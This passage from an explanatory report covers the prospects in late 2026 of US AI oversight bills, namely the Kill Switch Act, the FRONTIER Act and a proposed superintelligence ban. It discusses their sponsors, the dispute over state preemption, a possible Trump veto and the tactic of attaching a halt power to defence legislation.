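Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by late November, and both will have to be reintroduced if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3.

Lieu wants his bill passed before then, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. His position has improved since House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking leadership post, on November 18. Moran, a Republican, supports the bill, and in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.

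LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which was before two House committees. Its sponsors present it as compatible with the race against China. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promised protection from catastrophic risks "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The main dispute is now over whether states can keep stricter laws. On November 19 Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, outlined a version that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one, but she had not published the text a week later. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. A single national standard is part of what Obernolte, a Republican, was offering the industry, so Trahan's version could lose Republican votes.

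The ban is the least likely to pass. The Los Angeles Times gave it little chance in Congress in September, when Republicans were in control. Democratic control will help it get hearings, but it comes from the party's progressive wing, and many Democrats who want testing and disclosure may not want to stop development.

Trump has resisted broad federal oversight and could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to reach him. He would probably find the Kill Switch Act easiest to sign, because his own homeland security secretary would decide whether to use it. The FRONTIER Act would also leave the decision to one of his appointees, but it would limit his freedom to restrict models by other means. A default halt or an automatic trigger would require less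 willingness from officials later, but Congress would have to enact it under a president who now opposes slowing AI development.

Democrats could try to attach a halt power to legislation that Trump wants, such as the annual defence authorisation bill, which would make a veto more awkward for him. But this would also involve the armed services committees, where the Pentagon's objections have the most influence and a military exemption would be easiest to add.
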